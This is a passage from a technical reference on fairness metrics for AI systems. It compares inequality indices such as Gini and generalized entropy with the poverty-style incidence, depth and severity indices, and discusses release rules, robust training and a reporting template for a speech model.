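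Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, introduced these indices to algorithmic fairness. Researchers had many tests of whether an algorithm was fair but no principled way to say which of two unfair algorithms was worse. Speicher and colleagues gave each person a benefit of 1 for a correct decision, 2 for an undeserved favorable one and 0 for an undeserved unfavorable one, and measured the inequality of the benefits. Their main reason for choosing generalized entropy was that it splits exactly into two parts:

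$$GE_a = \sum_k w_k\left(\frac{\bar y_k}{\bar y}\right)^{a} GE_{a,k} + \frac{1}{a(a-1)}\sum_k w_k\left[\left(\frac{\bar y_k}{\bar y}\right)^{a}-1\right]$$

The first sum is inequality within groups, where *GE*ₐ,ₖ is the index for the members of group *k* and *ȳ*ₖ is their average benefit. The second is inequality between groups, the inequality that would remain if everyone received their group's average. In one of their examples, a classifier makes decisions about ten people in three groups, and its index is 0.2. The groups' average benefits are 1, 1.25 and 0.75, so inequality between groups accounts for 0.025 and inequality within them for 0.175.

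They then trained classifiers on COMPAS, a dataset of 5,786 criminal defendants, to predict who would commit another crime within two years. For logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, inequality between groups defined by race and gender was at most about 0.01, while overall inequality reached about 0.6. When they constrained a classifier to make its false negative rates more equal between white and nonwhite defendants, inequality among white defendants rose, and at some settings overall inequality rose too. Methods that equalize groups may therefore reduce a small part of the inequality while increasing inequality within groups.

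The small share of inequality between groups is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and a system is right 90 percent of the time for one group and 80 percent for another of equal size. The second group has twice the error rate, but inequality between the groups accounts for only about 2 percent of the total, because individual scores vary far more than the two group averages do.

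The benefit scores can also give a less accurate model a better (lower) index. The logistic regression model was right for 66 percent of the defendants and had an index of 0.145. A rule that labels everyone low-risk would be right only for the roughly 55 percent who did not reoffend, yet its index would be 0.059. The index would be lower because nobody would get less than they deserve and undeserved benefits would raise the mean. Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier with the lowest inequality can be arbitrarily less accurate than the best one.

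### Inequality of attention on Twitter

Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at Twitter, compared seven inequality metrics on Twitter data in *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*. The data covered more than 100 million accounts that posted in August 2021 and included how often other users saw, liked, shared or replied to their posts. Attention was so concentrated that the Gini coefficient was above 0.95 for every kind of interaction, and the top 1 percent of accounts received more than 70 percent of each.

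Two of the metrics, ratios between the top and bottom of the distribution, were undefined for everything except views because the bottom 20 percent of authors received no likes, shares or replies. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, also found fairness measures that sometimes can't be computed. Two other metrics, which compare the shares of the top and bottom by population percentage, barely differed between kinds of interaction. The Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index, which has a parameter for how much the low end counts, were stable but hard to explain. The share going to the top 1 percent did best because it was stable and easy to understand and differed greatly between algorithms, though it ignores how the other 99 percent share what is left.

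The metrics also helped locate a cause of the unequal attention. Recommended posts from accounts a reader didn't follow spread attention more unequally than posts from accounts the reader followed, especially among authors with few followers.

Speicher and colleagues correctly say that the Gini coefficient can't be decomposed. If everyone in one group scores 0.9 and everyone in an equally large group scores 0.6, each group's coefficient is 0 but the overall coefficient is 0.10. Lazovich and colleagues are therefore wrong to call the overall coefficient a weighted average of the coefficients for subgroups.

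These metrics don't require knowing anyone's race or gender, which platforms often don't record. But a lower Gini coefficient doesn't always mean smaller gaps between groups. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with six people in two groups. Transfers within each group lower the Gini coefficient from 0.25 to 0.21 and leave the group averages unchanged. If two people in different groups swap what they have, the group averages can become equal while the coefficient stays at 0.25.

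To see what happens in practice, they used 269 million tweets from 2021 by about 174,600 users whose accounts other researchers had linked to US voter records. For each day, they calculated the inequality of likes and retweets among users and the disparities between groups. The rank correlation between inequality and the groups' average distance from their overall mean reached 0.61 for single characteristics and 0.78 for pairs such as race and political affiliation. The correlation with the relative gap between the lowest and highest groups was weaker, and it was not significant for political affiliation alone.

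This doesn't establish that reducing inequality would narrow group gaps. A single very popular tweet raises both inequality and its author's group average on the same day. The average distance also grows with the total number of likes, even if each group's share stays the same, but the relative gap doesn't, which may partly explain the relative gap's weaker correlation. Ghosh and colleagues call for experiments. The Gini coefficient may be a useful warning sign on a platform without demographic data, but it can't show which groups are losing.

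### Leveling down

Update C shows the main difference between inequality indices and the FGT indices. It lowers the scores of the two best-served groups to 0.80 and helps nobody, yet the difference, both ratios, the Gini coefficient and generalized entropy all improve. An FGT index with a fixed line can't improve this way, because lowering a unit's score either raises its contribution to the index or leaves it unchanged. The mean and the worst group's score can't improve this way either.

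For generalized entropy with *a* = 2, the exact condition is that lowering a group's score slightly reduces the index whenever that score is above

$$\bar y\,(1 + C^2)$$

where *C*² is the variance of all the scores divided by the square of their mean. In the current version this is 0.826, so harming group 1 or group 2 counts as progress, and helping either of them counts as a setback. Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, give an extreme case from face recognition. An algorithm that declares every pair of faces a match has a false match rate of 100 percent for every group, and is therefore perfectly fair by these measures.

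Defenders of inequality measures can reply that nobody should use them alone. Howard and colleagues plot fairness against accuracy and keep only the algorithms that no other algorithm beats on both. In Vemury and Howard's presentation, this cuts the candidates from 127 to 9. One of the nine misses 0.38 percent of true matches and has a Gini-based disparity of 0.37, while another misses 0.22 percent but has a disparity of 0.54. Choosing between these two still requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for a lower disparity.

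The plot also measures accuracy by missed matches, so an algorithm that matches every pair would miss none and come first on both axes. NIST rules this out by setting each algorithm's threshold to meet a fixed false match rate, which serves the same purpose as the line in an FGT index.

There is still a good case for measuring inequality. On a social network, for example, attention is limited, so one author's gain is largely another's loss, and it is hard to say how many views are enough. An inequality index also needs no line, so nobody can improve the result by moving it. Unequal treatment can also be wrong in itself, and the FGT indices don't measure it above the line. If a hiring tool is much better at understanding men than women but scores above the line for both, the women still have a legitimate complaint.

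The case for the FGT indices is strongest when one user's good result takes nothing from another, as in transcription or medical advice. Reducing a well-served patient's accuracy doesn't help a badly served one, so a measure shouldn't count it as an improvement. However, the FGT indices don't reflect the harm in update C at all, while the mean does, falling from 0.805 to 0.740. In update A, depth and severity show harm to the worst-served group that isn't visible in the mean. Only update D is acceptable when the mean, depth and severity are used together.

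### Matching the summary to the question

*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to a whole field, surveying more than 400 studies of speech systems. It sorts the metrics researchers use into six families and shows which of seven definitions of fairness each family can measure. It also describes failures that word error rates may miss, in which case any summary of those rates will miss them too. For example, a system may cut off a speaker who pauses for cognitive reasons, or merge a child's voice with another speaker's, even if it would have transcribed the words correctly.

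Once the score records the right thing, the choice depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Question | Summary | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the system serve a randomly chosen user? | Mean | Depth and severity |
| Has the group that was served worst gained? | That group's score, with the group fixed in advance | The number of versions tried and the gain expected from chance |
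| How differently does the system treat two groups? | Difference or ratio | Both groups' actual rates |
| How evenly does it share something scarce? | Gini coefficient or top 1 percent share | The total amount shared |
| Is inequality mostly between groups or within them? | Generalized entropy | The group averages |
| How many users get less than enough? | Incidence | Results for nearby lines |
| How far short do they fall, and how badly off are the worst? | Depth and severity | The mean and the difference between groups |

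## Using an index as a release rule or training target

A badly chosen index does limited damage when it only describes a system. It does more damage when a company requires a low value for release or trains a model to lower it, because the easiest way to lower the index then determines which users get help.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a system fails three users, who score 0.72, 0.60 and 0.40 against a line at 0.80. The developer can raise their scores by at most 0.28 in total, divided among them in any way.

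| Plan | Scores | Incidence (P₀) | Depth (P₁) | Severity (P₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.72, 0.60, 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.283 | 0.108 |
| Lowest incidence | 0.80, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Lowest severity | 0.72, 0.64, 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.167 | 0.030 |
| Compromise | 0.80, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.167 | 0.042 |

To minimize incidence, the developer spends 0.08 on the first user and 0.20 on the second, which brings both to the line but leaves nothing for the third, the worst-served user. To minimize severity, the developer raises the third user to 0.60, level with the second, and splits the remaining 0.08 between them. No user reaches the line, but the lowest score is now 0.64. A release rule has the same effect. If incidence may not exceed one third, the developer can release only after the first of these plans. If severity may not exceed 0.05, the developer can release only after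 the second plan or the compromise.

Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, proved how a government that knows everyone's income can use a fixed budget to reduce each index the most. For incidence, and for any α below 1, the best use of the budget is to lift the least poor over the line. For any α above 1, it is to raise the poorest to a common level. Depth falls by the same amount however the government divides the money, as long as nobody receives more than they need to reach the line. For Sen's index, the best plan may help only the poorest, only the least poor, or some of each, depending on the incomes and the budget.

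Targeting incidence can also leave money unspent. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes a policymaker who lifts two people out of poverty and has $600 left, too little to lift either of the two people who are still poor. Spending it on them would not change the incidence of poverty, so a policymaker judged by incidence has no reason to spend it.

The compromise plan suits someone who thinks that being below the line is harmful in itself and that larger gaps are worse. This person could minimize *P*₂ + λ*P*₀, where λ is a fixed harm for each failed user. In the example, the compromise is best if λ is between about 0.035 and 0.125, which is the harm *P*₂ assigns to a user with a gap of between about 0.19 and 0.35.

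All of this assumes that a one-point improvement takes the same effort for every user, which is rarely true of AI systems. Improving transcription for a dialect with few recordings may take far more effort per point than improving it for a common one. Depth then does give guidance, because a developer minimizing it will start with the points that take the least effort. A developer minimizing severity will also consider the size of each user's gap. The third user's gap is five times the first user's at the start, so if a point for the third user takes more than five times as much effort, this developer will help the first user before the third.

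### When nobody knows exactly who is below the line

Governments don't know everyone's income, just as developers can't grade every answer an AI system gives. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* studies how to divide a budget under this kind of uncertainty. It uses household surveys from 34 countries, home to 76 percent of the world's extremely poor people, with the poverty line at $2.15 a day. The government in the model can't observe what a household consumes, only characteristics that officials could check, such as housing materials and appliances. A learning algorithm uses these characteristics to set each household's payment. The researchers trained the algorithm on 60 percent of each survey and tested it on the rest.

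Lowering the poverty rate to 1 percent in each of these countries, from 13 percent overall, would cost $211 billion a year. It would cost $52 billion if governments knew exactly what each household consumed. Paying everyone the full $2.15 a day would cost about five times the $211 billion. Using only a household's location would raise the cost by 45 percent, which suggests that a developer who knows only users' broad groups would waste a lot of effort.

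The study also proves a result about subgroups. Let *Y* be a person's consumption, *X* their observed characteristics, *t*(*X*) the payment, *c* the poverty line and *B* the budget per person. The result holds under these conditions:

- Among people with any given characteristics, consumption has a continuously differentiable distribution, with positive density everywhere between zero and the line.
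- The budget per person is above zero and below the poverty line.
- Payments can be any non-negative amount, depend only on the observed characteristics, and average no more than *B*.
- Each dollar paid raises a person's consumption by a dollar.

The policy that minimizes depth then also solves

$$\min_{t}\;\max_{x}\;\Pr\left[\,Y + t(X) < c \mid X = x\,\right]$$

Minimizing depth makes the highest poverty rate in any subgroup as low as the budget allows, where a subgroup is everyone with the same observed characteristics.

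Giving each member of a subgroup one more dollar reduces the shortfall of members who are below the line and does nothing for the others, so depth falls in proportion to the subgroup's poverty rate. A dollar per person reduces depth four times as much in a subgroup with a 40 percent poverty rate as in one with a 10 percent rate. The best policy therefore spends where the rate is highest until every subgroup that receives money has the same rate and the rest have lower ones. No policy with the same budget can achieve a lower maximum rate, because it would have to pay more to every subgroup that already receives money.

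This is consistent with Bourguignon and Fields. A government that knows every income can avoid wasting any money, so depth gives it no guidance. Otherwise, some of the money goes to people above the line, and depth favors the subgroups where less is lost this way.

The same argument applies to severity. An extra dollar per person lowers a subgroup's severity in proportion to its depth, so minimizing severity makes the highest depth in any subgroup as low as possible. A developer who cares about how far the worst-served group falls short, and not only how many of its members fail, should therefore minimize severity.

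For AI systems, the assumption about costs is again the weak point. If a point of improvement costs twice as much in one subgroup as in another, and both receive some of the budget, minimizing depth leaves the more expensive subgroup with twice the failure rate. The guarantee for the worst subgroup no longer holds, and the subgroup that is most expensive to help ends up worst off.

In the study's data, policies trained to minimize the depth of poverty reached a given poverty rate at the same or lower cost than policies trained to minimize the rate itself. Minimizing the rate is a harder statistical problem, because the algorithm has to estimate how many people in each subgroup are at each distance from the poverty line. The depth policies also raised the average logarithm of consumption, a common measure of welfare, by only 1 percent less than policies trained to maximize it. A developer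 who has to report the share of users a system fails may therefore do better by training on depth, though nobody has tested this on an AI system with these indices.

### What happened when schools had to raise pass rates

The US No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 judged schools by the share of students who scored "proficient", which is 1 minus incidence, and schools where too few did so faced sanctions. In *Left Behind By Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) compared Chicago fifth graders tested after the law took effect with students from earlier years who had similar previous scores. They made a related comparison for a similar reform Chicago introduced in 1996.

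Reading and math scores rose for students in the middle of the range. The least advantaged students did not score higher in either subject, and the evidence of gains among the most advantaged was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the choice of proficiency standard determines how teachers divide their time among students of different abilities. Bourguignon and Fields's result for incidence would predict this pattern, but the evidence comes from test scores, not records of how teachers spent their time. Weaker students may also have gained less because the extra teaching suited them less well.

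Pass rates also distort comparisons between groups, as Ho (2008) argued in *The problem with "proficiency"*. In *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, Ho and Reardon (2012) give an example based on a national reading test, in which 33 percent of white students and 69 percent of Black students score at or below the cutoff for "basic", a gap of 36 percentage points. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, their averages are about 0.94 standard deviations apart.

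Suppose every student in both groups improves by 0.3 standard deviations, so the distance between the averages stays the same. At the existing cutoff, the gap in pass rates narrows from 36 to 35 points. With the cutoff one standard deviation lower, it narrows from 23 to 17 points, and with the cutoff one standard deviation higher, it widens from 22 to 28. A politician could report progress, stagnation or decline from the same scores, because a pass rate changes only when students cross the cutoff, and the two groups have different numbers of students just below it.

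Depth is more consistent here. When everyone gains the same small amount, each group's depth falls by an amount proportional to its incidence, so the difference in depth always narrows if the group with the greater depth also has the higher incidence. But it narrows only because gains above the line don't count, so it isn't evidence that the averages have moved closer.

Ho and Reardon propose a measure that doesn't depend on a single cutoff. It starts from the probability that a randomly chosen student from one group outscores a randomly chosen student from the other, which is about 75 percent in this example both before and after the improvement. Researchers can estimate the measure from pass rates at several cutoffs, so they can make this comparison when evaluators publish incidence at several lines. The emphasis on pass rates also left researchers with less information. Ho and Reardon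 cite a 2007 report that found only 24 states had the averages and standard deviations needed to compare Black and white students in reading.

The school evidence applies only partly to AI developers. A teacher who spends an hour with one student can't spend it with another, whereas a better model can help all users at once. Teachers also know which students are close to passing, while developers may know little about individual users. The comparison is closer for work with a fixed budget, such as collecting recordings, paying graders or fixing reported failures before a release date.

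It is closest when a developer trains directly on incidence. A training algorithm adjusts a model in the direction that lowers its objective, but a tiny change in a score hardly ever changes a pass into a fail, so it has no direction to follow. The usual solution is to replace the sudden jump at the line with a smooth curve such as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(y-z)/0.05}}$$

This curve is steepest at the line. In the three-user example, a small improvement for the user at 0.72 lowers the objective about 400 times as much as the same improvement for the user at 0.40. If the objective is severity, the improvement for the user at 0.40 lowers it five times as much as the one for the user at 0.72. Training on a smoothed pass rate therefore concentrates on users near the cutoff, much as the Chicago schools seem to have done, even though no one decided that it should.

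### Training on the worst losses

Machine learning researchers already train models on objectives closely related to depth and severity. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, where the loss measures how badly the model does on each example. Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the highest average loss that can result from reweighting the examples within set limits.

Let *ℓ* be the loss and *L* the weight on each example, where *L* is never negative and averages 1. Write (*x*)₊ for *x* if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any threshold η,

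$$E[L\ell] = \eta + E[L(\ell-\eta)] \le \eta + E[L(\ell-\eta)_+]$$

One way to limit the weights is to let none exceed 1/β. The highest possible average loss is then the average over the worst share β of the examples, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that comes from finance. Another way is to require that the average of (*L* − 1)², known as the chi-square divergence, be at most ρ. Applying each limit to the inequality, with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for the second, and choosing the threshold that gives the lowest bound leads to the dual forms:

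$$\text{CVaR}_\beta = \min_\eta\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\beta}\,E[(\ell-\eta)_+]\right\}$$

$$R_\rho = \min_\eta\left\{\eta + \sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{E[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]}\right\}$$

CVaR contains the average excess above a threshold, and the chi-square version contains the root mean square of the excess. If the loss is 1 minus the score, a threshold of η for the loss is the same as a line at *z* = 1 − η for the score. The two objectives then contain depth and the square root of severity:

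$$\text{CVaR}_\beta = \min_z\left\{1 - z + \frac{z}{\beta}P_1(z)\right\}, \qquad R_\rho = \min_z\left\{1 - z + \sqrt{1+\rho}\;z\sqrt{P_2(z)}\right\}$$

A person chooses the line for an FGT index and can give a reason for it, whereas in robust training the line is whatever value minimizes the expression. For CVaR, the line falls where incidence equals β, so if β is 0.05, it is the score that 5 percent of users fall below. This line rises as the model improves, so training keeps focusing on the 5 percent with the lowest scores even if they are already well served, while training on an FGT index stops when everybody reaches the line.

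Models A and B, the five-user models from the start of this reference, show the similarity. Both have two users below 0.80, with scores of 0.60 and 0.60 for model A and 0.76 and 0.44 for model B. With β at 0.4, CVaR is 0.40 for both models, and they also tie on depth. With ρ at 1.5, the chi-square objective is 0.40 for model A and 0.44 for model B, so model B is worse, as it is on severity. But the line that gives model B's value is 0.93, which is higher than any user's score. This is harmless mathematically, but 0.93 would be hard to defend as a standard of acceptable service.

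Unlike a breakdown by group, robust training doesn't need group labels. Any group that makes up at least a share β of the users has an average loss no higher than CVaR. The same is true of the chi-square objective if ρ is 1/β − 1. Duchi and Namkoong developed much of the statistical theory, and Hashimoto and colleagues used the chi-square version in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). They were concerned that badly served users would leave, so their group would have less weight in the next round of training and the next model would serve it worse. In a test of text autocompletion, robust training made users from the minority group more satisfied.

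The guarantee covers only the data used to compute the objective. A large network can fit nearly all its training examples, bringing both the average and the worst losses close to zero, and still fail a group in use. Mislabeled examples can also have a high loss even when the model is right, and robust training gives them extra weight, as the severity index does.

A developer can also change each group's share of the training data instead of changing the objective. Many researchers aim for equal shares, which can be expensive. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, asked whether equal shares are necessary. Their theoretical model has four subgroups, formed from two features. One feature always matches the correct label, and the other may mislead, as when a classifier learns to recognize waterbirds by the water behind them. They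 calculated test accuracy for 117,649 mixes of training data, weighting the subgroups equally. Equal shares gave 92.1 percent, and every mix in the best tenth gave about 91.8 percent or more.

That average can hide a loss for the worst-served subgroups. Suppose the misleading feature matches the label in 65 percent of the training examples instead of 50 percent. A new calculation with the same model gives 94.0 percent accuracy for the two subgroups where the feature matches and 89.6 percent for the two where it doesn't. The average is still 91.8 percent, but the worst accuracy has fallen by 2.5 points. In experiments on images and text, Pan and colleagues report that several mixes gave the worst group about the same accuracy as equal shares did. Developers therefore have more freedom than a teacher with a fixed number of hours, but they still have to check the worst-served subgroups after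 changing the mix.

### Setting the release rule

A release rule based only on a total lets gains for some groups offset losses to others. A safer rule requires that severity not rise and that no group's own depth rise by more than sampling error can explain. In the speech example, the severity requirement alone would have stopped the release of the model with two layers removed, which passed on the average, incidence and depth.

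In small groups, almost any measured loss could be due to sampling error, so the second part protects these groups only once the developer has enough data to detect a loss that matters.

The developer also has to compute the index on data not used for training or for choosing between versions. The poverty study is a good model, because the researchers published their procedures in advance and tuned the algorithm only on the training data. They experimented freely on one survey, from Malawi, and told readers to treat its results with more caution.

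### A reporting template

The right-hand column fills in the template for the speech model, before and after the removal of two layers.

| What to report | Entry for the speech model |
|---|---|
| Unit, score and line, with the reason for the line | Utterances, each given its group's word accuracy. The line is 0.80, a round number that still needs a reason |
| Mean | WER of 21.6%, then 21.1% |
| All three indices, with 95% intervals | Incidence 71.1%, then 53.6%. Depth 0.0325, then 0.0310. Severity 0.0025, then 0.0031. Intervals require data on individual speakers |
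| Group profile: size, line and three indices for every group | For Black speakers, 29.5% of utterances: incidence 100% both times, depth 0.090, then 0.101, severity 0.0081, then 0.0103 |
| Range of lines tested | WER ceilings from 15% to 27.5%. Pruning makes severity worse above about 15.1% and depth worse above about 20.4% |
| Comparability checks | Reference transcripts need an audit by group. The severity result survives if errors inflate Black speakers' WER by up to 6.6 points |
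| Release rule and number of versions tried | No rise in severity. Five versions, including the original |

The blank spaces also let a reader see that the line has no justification yet and that nobody can calculate an interval from the published group averages. A developer who reported only the fall in incidence would have hidden both problems.

Severity is the hardest entry to explain. In *Simple Distribution Sensitive Welfare Measures*, Kraay, Lakner and colleagues (2025) searched EconLit, a database of economics research, for the names of poverty measures. They found 40,832 documents that mention the poverty rate or headcount and 473 that mention the squared poverty gap, which is severity. In documents from development banks, the counts were 26,730 and 681. They think one likely reason is that measures like severity are hard to explain or lack intuitive units. The headcount is also older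 and often all a writer needs, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole difference.

They also prove that no measure can at once be in units of income, equal the weighted average of its group values, and improve whenever money moves from a richer person to a poorer one without reversing their order. Choosing between severity, which can be broken down by group, and the equivalent WER, which has a natural unit, involves the same trade-off.

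Kraay and colleagues propose using the average factor by which incomes must be multiplied to reach a reference level. This is a scaled version of Sterck's measure and can be limited to people below a poverty line. If each user who passes has a factor of 1, the average is 1.13 for model A and 1.17 for model B, so scores would have to rise by an average of 13 and 17 percent, respectively, for everyone to reach the line. This average is much easier to explain than severity and ranks the models the same way, but like Sterck's measure, it becomes infinite if any user scores zero.

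For most AI systems, it is better to keep severity in the release rule and the technical table, and to explain the result to other readers by describing the change in error rate for the group that caused it. For the speech model, a developer could write: "Removing two layers lowered the average error rate, but raised it from 27.2 to 28.1 percent for Black speakers, whom the system already served worst. When we give larger failures more weight, the system is worse overall, by about as much as if everyone's error rate had risen from 24.0 to 24.4 percent."
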